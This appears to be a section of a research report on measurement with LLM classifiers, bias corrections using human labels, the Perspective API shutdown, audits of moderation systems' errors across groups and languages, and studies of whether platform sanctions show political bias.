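The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 11 points. Adding the classifier's labels on the other 1,800 posts improves the estimate only slightly because the classifier makes so many mistakes in group B. Egami and colleagues found a similar result when they estimated the share of toxic texts with labels from Flan-UL2, an older model. The uncorrected estimate was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the typical error was 4.9 points after correction and 5.0 points using the human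 labels alone. The correction helped more when the model was more accurate. For misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3.

Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic about corrections. They tested 21 ways of using human labels, including design-based supervised learning. When they simply added human labels to the LLM's, between 30% and 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference still showed a statistically significant one. With 100 human labels and no LLM, the rate was about 10%. The statistical corrections also greatly reduced false findings, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply adding human labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no LLM gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

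The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Baumann and colleagues check whether a result is statistically significant, while Egami and colleagues measure how far the estimate is from the truth. A correction can bring an estimate slightly closer to the truth and still leave a margin of error too wide for the result to be significant. Either way, a researcher who can afford 1,000 human labels should analyse them on their own before adding a classifier.

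### Keeping the probabilities

Researchers can make a corrected estimate more precise by storing the model's probabilities instead of only its final labels. Suppose a model gives two posts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 of being hateful. Both posts get a hard label of 1. If people judge the second post harmless, the correction is −1 with the hard label but only −0.55 with the probability. Smaller corrections make the estimate depend less on which posts are in the sample.

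In *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026), Wang and Li compared hard labels with category probabilities from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. The models classified news sentences, possible hate speech and reports of protests. Without human labels to correct the results, probabilities gave more accurate regression results than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With correction, they did better in all nine. Using probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with the simpler correction and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning.

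Keeping the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels brings a modest practical gain. With design-based supervised learning, it reduced the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy by about 6% to 12% on news and protests, and by between 0% and 6% on hate speech. But it requires no extra human work, and researchers who store only the labels cannot recover the probabilities later.

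The choice of correction also matters in Wang and Li's hate-speech results. With 300 human labels, the simpler correction did worse than the human labels alone in five of six versions. Design-based supervised learning did better than the human labels alone in all six, probably because its second model learns how much weight to give the LLM's labels.

On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels came closer to the truth than any corrected version. The models' bias was apparently smaller than the noise that a sample of 450 human labels added. But a researcher can't know this in advance, and can't calculate a valid margin of error for the result without human labels.

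### When the human labels are biased

All these corrections move the estimate towards the result human annotators would have reached by labelling the whole collection. Wang and Li state that no correction can remove systematic errors in the reference labels, which can come from the choice of annotators or their ignorance of a dialect.

A correction based on biased labels can make a false finding worse. Suppose the annotators judge group A correctly but, like the classifier, mistake 12 harmless posts in group B for hateful ones. They now count 32 of the 100 sampled posts from group B as hateful. The classifier flagged 28 of these and missed 4, so the correction raises its count for the group from 280 posts to 320. The reported gap grows from 8 percentage points to 12, although the true gap is zero.

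The sample also has to come from the collection under study. Labels from an old dataset of tweets collected by searching for hate words can't substitute, because nobody knows how likely each post in the new study was to be in that dataset.

### The closure of Perspective API

Researchers can repeat or extend a study only while its classifier remains available. Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, closes on 31 December 2026. The Perspective API closure notice cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help with moving to another one.

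Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter text for training such models.

Jigsaw periodically retrained the scorer without giving researchers version numbers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Pozzobon and others rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models that a benchmark had compared by toxicity.

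An unannounced update to a classifier can bias a study of trends by causing differential error, with error rates that differ between dates rather than between groups. Suppose 10% of posts are toxic in both 2021 and 2022, and the classifier always misses 20% of them. If an update lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 4%, the reported share of toxic posts falls from 17% to 12%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that people have become more polite. Researchers could detect this mistake by checking the classifier against human labels for a random sample of posts from each year, but not from a single accuracy figure for both years.

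Closed LLMs carry the same risk. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change them without notice and withdraw older versions. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend models with published weights and clear version numbers, because researchers can keep a copy. They also want any replacement for Perspective to be independent of a single company and to publish its training data and annotation rules. None of the tools they examined has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures.

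Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. They published identifiers instead of the texts, so checking a score requires finding the original post, and some posts have since disappeared. From January 2027, a researcher who wants to continue an old series of Perspective scores will have to rescore the earlier posts with a different classifier, which is possible only if someone kept those posts.

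## Who is over-flagged and who is left unprotected by moderation systems

Researchers can correct an average across many posts for a classifier's errors, but a platform has to act on each post. Outside auditors have measured how often websites' moderation systems flag harmless posts and miss attacks. The groups most affected by these errors differ by system and by the kind of text.

### From a score to a decision

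Most moderation systems return a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, so a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scored 0.7. The platform chooses a *threshold*, the score above which it acts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to apply it: showing the scores to human moderators, sending them only the posts near the threshold, or automatically removing everything above it. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, advises against full automation.

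People whose posts are removed can appeal to the platform and, in the EU, to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026).

The table gives invented error rates for one classifier at three thresholds. The classifier often wrongly flags posts in one dialect as abusive. It also gives low scores to attacks on disabled people, because such attacks seldom contain slurs.

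| Threshold for removal | Harmless posts removed: dialect speakers | Harmless posts removed: others | Attacks left up: on disabled people | Attacks left up: on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 3% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6% | 25% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches another 45 of every 100 attacks on disabled people, but it also removes another 18 of every 100 harmless posts by dialect speakers. Harmless posts are far more common than attacks. If dialect speakers write 100,000 harmless posts and disabled people receive 500 attacks, the lower threshold catches 225 more attacks and removes 18,000 more harmless posts.

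Human review of posts scored between 0.5 and 0.9 would help if the reviewers understood the dialect and didn't simply accept the classifier's output, which Hartmann and colleagues warn about. A platform could also use a lower threshold for attacks on disabled people, since a post often names the group it attacks, but it would have to guess who speaks a dialect in order to use a higher threshold for those speakers.

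A badly placed threshold can also make a fairly good classifier look poor. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written texts, Perspective scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. But at the threshold Hartmann and colleagues used, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services that websites can use to score posts. They ran the tests between March and August 2024, so the results may not hold for current versions. Besides ToxiGen, they used three sets of texts written by people. The table covers two of these: Civil Comments, which has long online comments, and SBIC, which has more stereotypes and indirect hate.

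| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the indirect hate. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may flatter it, because Jigsaw published that dataset.

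Moderation systems flagged harmless texts most often when they were about Black, LGBTQ+, Jewish or Muslim people. In an extreme case, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The systems were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

The texts about each group also differ, so the researchers replaced terms such as "Muslim" with majority counterparts such as "Christian" in templates and real posts. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people mostly received lower scores than "white", which would help explain the missed attacks.

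The finding about disabled people is less certain. The swap test had no templates about disability and only 31 real posts. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service ranked texts about disabled people more accurately than texts about any other group. Some of the supposed errors were also disputable. When two of the researchers reread a sample, they judged 2% to 13% of each service's false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of its misses to be harmless.

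### Seven systems and the same sentences

Using the same sentences for every group removes other differences between the texts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]". They tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on these sentences. They did not give the LLMs a definition of hate speech. All the versions tested are old as of December 2026.

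The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems also differed by group:

| Group in the hateful sentences | Mistral service | OpenAI service | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| "Woke people" | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that a platform's choice of system largely determines what its users may say. Average scores alone can't establish that, because each system has its own threshold for flagging posts. Mistral's threshold appears to be about 0.63 and OpenAI's about 0.40, so a post may score lower on OpenAI's system and still get the same decision.

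OpenAI's service scored the same sentences almost twice as high for Christians as for "woke people", so at any single threshold it would probably catch more of the attacks on Christians. This may be deliberate, since most hate-speech policies protect religion but not being "woke". Across all systems, the average score was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, compared with 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for ideology. A platform that wants to protect people from attacks on their class or politics would need to check that its classifier catches them.

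The researchers also tested positive sentences, including praise of Ku Klux Klan members, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored at 0.03. Whether such praise breaks the rules depends on the policy, and some platforms would want to remove it.

### Twitch's chat filter

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that the live-video site Twitch offers streamers for holding back chat messages. Twitch runs this filter itself, whereas the studies above tested services that a website might buy. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers set up streams that nobody else could watch and had bots post more than 107,000 messages, with the hate-speech filters at their strictest setting.

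Two of the four message sets, SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus, came from real posts. The other two were ToxiGen and DynaHate, a set of texts composed to fool classifiers. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, and its rate varied greatly by source:

| Message set | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
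| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |

AutoMod apparently relied on slurs to detect hate. When researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had let through and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur, AutoMod blocked all of them.

Twitch's AutoMod filter also blocks harmless messages that contain sensitive phrases. Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise forbidden words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless statements around them, for example for teaching. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because the researchers picked the phrases for their sensitivity, these figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary supportive messages, but they do show that AutoMod fails to apply the exception in Twitch's guidelines.

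The results by targeted group also depend on the message set. With only the disability filter on, AutoMod caught 44% of the disability-related hate in DynaHate and 3% in ToxiGen. Across all the sets, with every hate filter on, it blocked hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities more often than hate against other groups. A group attacked mostly with slurs will seem well protected by such a filter, even if the filter misses nearly every politely worded attack on that group.

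In one comparison, seven open language models given Twitch's guidelines caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages. Twitch's own filter, AutoMod, caught 24% of them. Part of the gap may be because a live chat filter has to decide almost instantly.

### Results by targeted group in 2026

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The test set, HateBenchSet, contains 7,838 texts that six LLMs wrote about 34 groups. The table is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

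| Category under attack | Hateful texts missed | Flagged texts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Origin | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| Disability | 18.8% | 10.6% |
| Race | 20.5% | 12.3% |
| Gender | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| Sexuality | 27.0% | 15.6% |

Llama Guard 3 did worst on sexuality in both columns, so a different threshold would improve one figure at the expense of the other. The prevalence of hateful texts partly explains the last column but can't explain the misses. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, regenerated the dataset and found that texts about disability and sexuality were the least often hateful.

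For individual groups, the F1 score ranged from 93% for Christians to 64% for straight people. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of 34 groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language will show a gap of about nine points between the best and the worst. This 29-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

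Becker and colleagues found an even larger problem with texts about gay people. They set each detector's threshold to maximize its overall F1 score, but such a threshold can work badly for a particular group. Most detectors wrongly flagged many harmless ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". The paper reports that Perspective flagged 87 hateful and 508 harmless texts about this group. These counts can't be right as described, since the design produced only 486 texts per group. GPT-5-mini also supplied most of the reference labels. The problem didn't appear on the original dataset, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their thresholds.

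It is also unclear how far results on machine-written text apply to platforms. Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 85% on HateBenchSet to 56% on human-written posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In the study by Becker and colleagues, Perspective scored 0.93 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.48 on human posts. Some of the drop occurs because the datasets define hate differently.

The audits' most consistent finding is that several systems too readily flag harmless statements that mention gay people. Their findings on disability differ, as it is among the weakest categories for the commercial services but about average for Llama Guard 3.

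### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

According to Sabadin and colleagues, all four models in the original HateCheck tests wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs, the insults that a group's members use among themselves. The models classified only 18% to 40% of these cases correctly, and the two commercial services did worst. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contain many examples of it.

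Newer systems still make this mistake. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model that screens text for harm, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs in their test. It also flagged about 65% of *counter-speech*, posts that quote or mention hate to oppose it. A post such as "My landlord called refugees vermin and I told him to be ashamed" contains the insult it condemns. If a platform removes the post, it silences someone defending the group under attack.

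Systems disagree most about slurs in friendly sentences. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences like "All [slur] are great people" with slurs for Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. The right label depends on who is speaking to whom, so neither system is plainly wrong.

Such errors can make whole accounts look toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes in which a toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly as practice in coping with real hostility.

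### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues also compared languages, using the HateCheck test suites, which consist of templated sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for example by denying a hateful claim, and the hateful sentences contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows results for two guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

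| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models flag the smallest share of harmless posts in Hindi, but this is because they process Hindi poorly, and they also miss much more hate in it. Counting only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers appear to be the best treated. PolyGuard flags a larger share of harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language tested, and it still misses more hate in Arabic than in most of the others.

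The 8B version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the smallest version at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine of the eleven languages, but it stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

The false positive rates would be far lower on ordinary posts, since every harmless test case was written to look like hate. The guard models were also tested outside their main task, which is screening requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells a different kind of detection, although they tested none of its products. The differences in how much hate was missed are large enough to be credible despite these limitations.

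### What platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). The first reports in a common, machine-readable format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

Most moderation decisions are automated. One Instagram report listed 716,246 hate-speech removals, of which 639,852 (89%) involved no human review, according to INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. TikTok (2025) gives about 27.8 million removals for the first half of that year.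 If the same percentages applied then, about 600,000 of those removals were automated mistakes.

Meta's reported "automation overturn rate" was 7.47% for both Facebook and Instagram in 2024, according to PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4M content actions under EU's Digital Services Act*. A rate based on reversed decisions leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups. If one group successfully appeals 60 of the removals and the other only 20, the second group will appear to suffer a third as many mistakes. The monitoring described in X's *DSA Transparency Report* has a similar weakness. Reviewers check an automated rule before launch, and afterwards X looks for unusual changes in the rule's volume or in complaints and reversals. A steady error against people who rarely complain could go unnoticed.

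In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

The common format for reports under the DSA lets outsiders compare a platform's own figures across languages, such as German and Polish. Kieran Maynard, who combined the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025, describes a table with accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. But none of the tables Maynard lists is broken down by the author's group or by the group under attack, and a single figure for English averages over all its dialects. The DSA's separate database of individual moderation decisions can't fill the gap because platforms don't have to record a post's language there, as *Trading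 nuance for scale?* points out.

### The case for one rule

Platforms have a good argument for automation. Human review is slow and exposes reviewers to distressing material, and the volume is large. Perspective alone was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. The experts who advised Facebook accepted a mix of automated and human review as appropriate for the volume of posts, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

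Some users also try to get around the rules. When Shukla and colleagues made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of sensitive phrases, AutoMod's detection rate fell from 100% to as little as 4%. Publishing a platform's exact thresholds would make evasion easier, which is one reason to keep them secret.

A uniform rule has advantages. Two people who post the same words get the same decision, and the platform doesn't need to guess anyone's race or politics. Automation seems to make decisions more consistent, since *Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated decisions were faster and more uniform across countries, while manual ones more often applied to particular territories.

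Critics reply that a rule is uniform only if the platform applies it uniformly. A policy may protect Arabic and English speakers in the same words, but a classifier that misses 63% of hate in one language and 9% in the other protects them unequally. Critics can accept one rule for all groups and still ask the platform to measure its errors by group, then fix the classifier or send more posts to human reviewers where it is weak.

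Loosening enforcement for everyone is a poor way to fix uneven moderation. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report to EU regulators under DSA* reports that Meta told regulators it had recognised and reversed over-enforcement in late 2024. Such a change can restore many harmless posts, but it may also leave more attacks up, and the overall numbers don't show which groups gained and which lost.

### What outsiders can't learn

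Auditors can test a commercial service by buying access or test Twitch by setting up a private stream, but they can't test the classifiers inside Facebook or TikTok in these ways. They don't know those classifiers' scores or thresholds, or which posts a person reviewed. They also can't see most removed posts, and without a random sample of the posts left up, they can't estimate how much hate a platform misses.

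The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues note that this right doesn't cover outside suppliers of classifiers, such as Jigsaw. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

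A proper audit would need a random sample of posts, including removed ones, with each post's score, language and final decision. People who understand the language and dialect would then label the sample under the platform's own policy. That would give error rates by language and by targeted group. To compare error rates between groups of authors, the auditor would also have to ask a sample of authors which groups they belong to, because the platform may not have that information.

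## Whether unequal sanctions show political bias

American conservatives have long complained that platforms treat them unfairly. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether platforms deny people service because of their speech or affiliations, according to Jackson (2025), in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. The argument behind the complaint usually runs as follows:

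1. Platforms remove posts and suspend accounts more often on the right than on the left.
2. A neutral policy would sanction both sides equally often.
3. The platforms' policies are therefore biased against conservatives.

The second premise is demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier fails when one group breaks the rules more often. The three invented platforms in the table each remove 2% of right-wing posts and 0.5% of left-wing posts, a ratio of 4 to 1.

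| Cause of the gap | Posts that break the written rule (right, left) | Share of those removed (right, left) | Posts that would break a rule both sides accept (right, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | 4%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 4%, 1% |
| Biased enforcement | 2.5%, 2.5% | 80%, 20% | 2.5%, 2.5% |
| Biased rule | 4%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 4%, 4% |

The third platform enforces its rule evenly, but the rule covers an offence common on the right and omits an equally harmful one common on the left.

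A platform may also be biased even if one side behaves worse. Suppose 4% of right-wing posts and 1% of left-wing posts break a rule, and the platform catches 80% of the right's violations but only 20% of the left's. It would then remove 3.2% of right-wing posts and 0.2% of left-wing ones, and the difference in behaviour would explain only part of that 16-to-1 ratio. Equal sanctions wouldn't prove neutrality either, since a platform could overlook more violations by the side that commits more. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* asserts that Twitter and Facebook relaxed their rules for Trump supporters to avoid looking biased.

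### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes the best-known study of this argument, by Mosleh and four colleagues, which appeared in Nature that year. They started with 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and selected 4,500 who had posted #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had posted #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each user had linked to in the month before the election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

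To measure link quality, the researchers took the 20 most shared news sites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers and a panel of 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, rated how trustworthy each of the 60 sites was. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the panel rated the conservative New York Post and the Daily Mail fairly high, along with the New York Times, and put sites such as Before It's News at the bottom. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump-group user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-group user. The Trump group also shared more of these links when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings.

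The researchers then simulated a policy that ignores politics. Suppose every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% risk of suspension. A user who shares *n* such links has a probability of suspension of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10 links and 63% for 100. Under this policy, Twitter would have suspended 2.41 times as many users from the Trump group as from the Biden group. The results were equivalent with the fact-checkers' ratings.

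The simulated ratio of 2.41 is well below the actual 4.4, but the difference is not an estimate of bias, because the simulated ratio depends on the assumed risk per link. If that risk were much smaller, the ratio would approach the ratio between the two groups' average numbers of low-quality links, while at a risk close to 100% it would depend only on how many users in each group had shared at least one. Twitter also suspended people for other reasons. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy movement. David Broniatowski told Jackson that these accounts disproportionately shared content from right-wing accounts. The researchers also estimated that users in the Trump group were more likely to be bots.

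The study therefore refutes the second premise but doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. Techdirt concludes that sharing nonsense, not ideology, determined who got suspended. The study can't establish that, because political leaning and sharing low-quality links were correlated in the sample. The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* reports that the researchers said they had not proved the companies unbiased.

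Mosleh and colleagues found the same association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, drawn from Facebook, Twitter and survey experiments. In one experiment across 16 countries, conservatives shared more plainly false claims about Covid-19 than liberals did. In another dataset, conservative politicians in the United States, Germany and Britain linked to lower-quality sites. These results support the claim that behaviour differs, but they are not evidence about enforcement, because the datasets cover what people share and not whom platforms punish.

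### If the hashtag is wrong about the user

The 9,000 users' political leanings were guessed from hashtags, without asking them how they voted. The guesses will sometimes be wrong, for example when someone posts #Trump2020 to mock it.

Random mistakes in identifying which candidate users supported would make the gap look smaller than it is. If a tenth of each group really supported the other candidate, the observed rates of 19.6% and 4.5% would come from true rates of about 21.5% for Trump supporters and 2.6% for Biden supporters, a ratio of 8 to 1.

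Classification mistakes could inflate the ratio of Trump to Biden suspension rates if the misclassified accounts were also more likely to be suspended. Suppose a tenth of the Trump group were spammers who added a popular hashtag to every post, Twitter suspended all of them, and the Biden group had no such spammers. The suspension rate for the real Trump supporters would then be 10.7%, and the ratio would fall from 4.4 to 2.4.

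This is a realistic worry. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at accounts included in its sample because of a neutral tweet. Scams made up 23.2% of the other tweets from accounts that Twitter suspended, compared with 0.2% of those from accounts it did not suspend.

### Who defines misinformation

Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University told Jackson that many conservatives will not accept such research, because it assumes that somebody's definition of misinformation is correct. If fact-checkers lean left, even-handed enforcement of their verdicts will still be biased. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute cited a 2023 survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

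The Republican-only ratings are a good response to the charge that the raters were biased, but a weaker response to the charge that the list of sites was biased. If the 60 sites left out untrustworthy left-wing ones, no panel of raters could correct the omission. Choosing the most shared sites in each category makes such an omission less likely, but someone still had to decide which sites counted as hyper-partisan or fake.

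A critic could also accept every rating and object to the rule itself. Mosleh and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their politics, from disparate impact, where a rule applied to everyone affects one side more. They argue that reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal that justifies the impact. Someone who thinks adults should be free to share bad links will disagree, and counting links cannot resolve this disagreement because it is about values.

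Rating whole sites is also crude, because it counts a true football report on an untrustworthy site as low quality and misses false claims posted without a link. The researchers never saw Twitter's reasons for any suspension, but they reply that they don't need to, because they claim only that a gap in sanctions "does not on its own constitute evidence of political bias". David Rand, one of the five researchers, said the point would be the same if liberals shared more misinformation and were suspended more. He also warned that the users were not representative of Americans and that the pattern might differ at other times.

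### Which party's posts receive Community Notes

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of the fact-checkers and site ratings. Users of X (formerly Twitter) can propose a Community Note explaining why a post is misleading. Other users rate the note, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The study examined 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024.

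| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and those notes were rated helpful about 1.5 times as often, so Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes. The difference in proposed notes could reflect users targeting political opponents. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, for example, and only 13 were rated helpful. But the gap was wider among notes rated helpful, which require agreement across the political divide. If Democrats were simply proposing more unfair notes, that requirement should have narrowed the gap.

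Here too the researchers had to estimate the authors' politics. They used two methods based on the accounts a user follows, one of them Barberá's, and had GPT-4o mini read the user's tweets when the two disagreed or one was missing. Used alone, the two methods gave ratios of 2.1 and 1.7. Combining them may have removed random mistakes, which would bring the ratio closer to the truth. But if GPT-4o mini treated misleading claims as a sign that the author was a Republican, the combination would exaggerate the gap. There is still a gap at the lower ratio of 1.7, which does not depend on the model.

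Republicans do not seem to receive more notes simply because they post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats wrote more than Republicans did. But they did not compare how many people saw each side's posts. If Republicans' posts reached more readers, that could explain part of the gap, because a post that nobody reads is unlikely to get a note.

The study makes it much harder to attribute the difference in misinformation to biased fact-checkers. It doesn't test how X or any other platform decides on removals and suspensions.

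### YouTube comments with similar content

Another approach is to compare sanctions for similar content. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, collected 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos in January 2018 and looked for them again in June, counting any that had disappeared as moderated. They found that 4.20% of comments under right-leaning videos had disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones.

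Comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more often judged false by fact-checkers. The researchers therefore calculated a *propensity score* for each comment, the probability that a comment with its characteristics would appear under a right-leaning video. They then compared comments from the two sides with nearly equal scores. The removal rates became 2.52% and 2.51%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points.

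*Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020), by the same team, describes this as failing one fairness criterion and passing another. Removal rates differ overall, which fails demographic parity, but they do not differ among comments that are alike in the respects that may justify removal, which passes a version of equalised odds.

The result depends on which factors the researchers controlled for. One control was whether fact-checkers had rated the video false. The result held when the researchers assumed that fact-checkers were slightly biased against conservatives, but when they assumed a strong bias, YouTube's moderation also looked biased against the right. Another control was how extreme the channel was. Comments on extreme channels were about 50% more likely to disappear than those on centrist ones, and more of the extreme channels were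 on the right. If a channel's extremeness is not a fair reason to remove comments, controlling for it hides a bias against the right.

Jiang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether YouTube's software, an employee, the video's owner or the commenter had removed a comment. They assigned each comment the political leaning of its video, so a liberal arguing under a conservative video counted as part of the right.

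Biased enforcement does happen elsewhere. University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* describes research by Justin Huang and colleagues on more than a hundred Reddit communities, which documented political bias in volunteer moderators' decisions to remove comments. Users may not know that a volunteer, rather than the company, removed their comment.

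### Removals that users report

Other groups besides conservatives also report more removals. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Content taken down | Account taken down |
|---|---|---|
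| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

Black participants also lost accounts more often than white ones (16% against 10%), although the two groups did not differ significantly in content removals.

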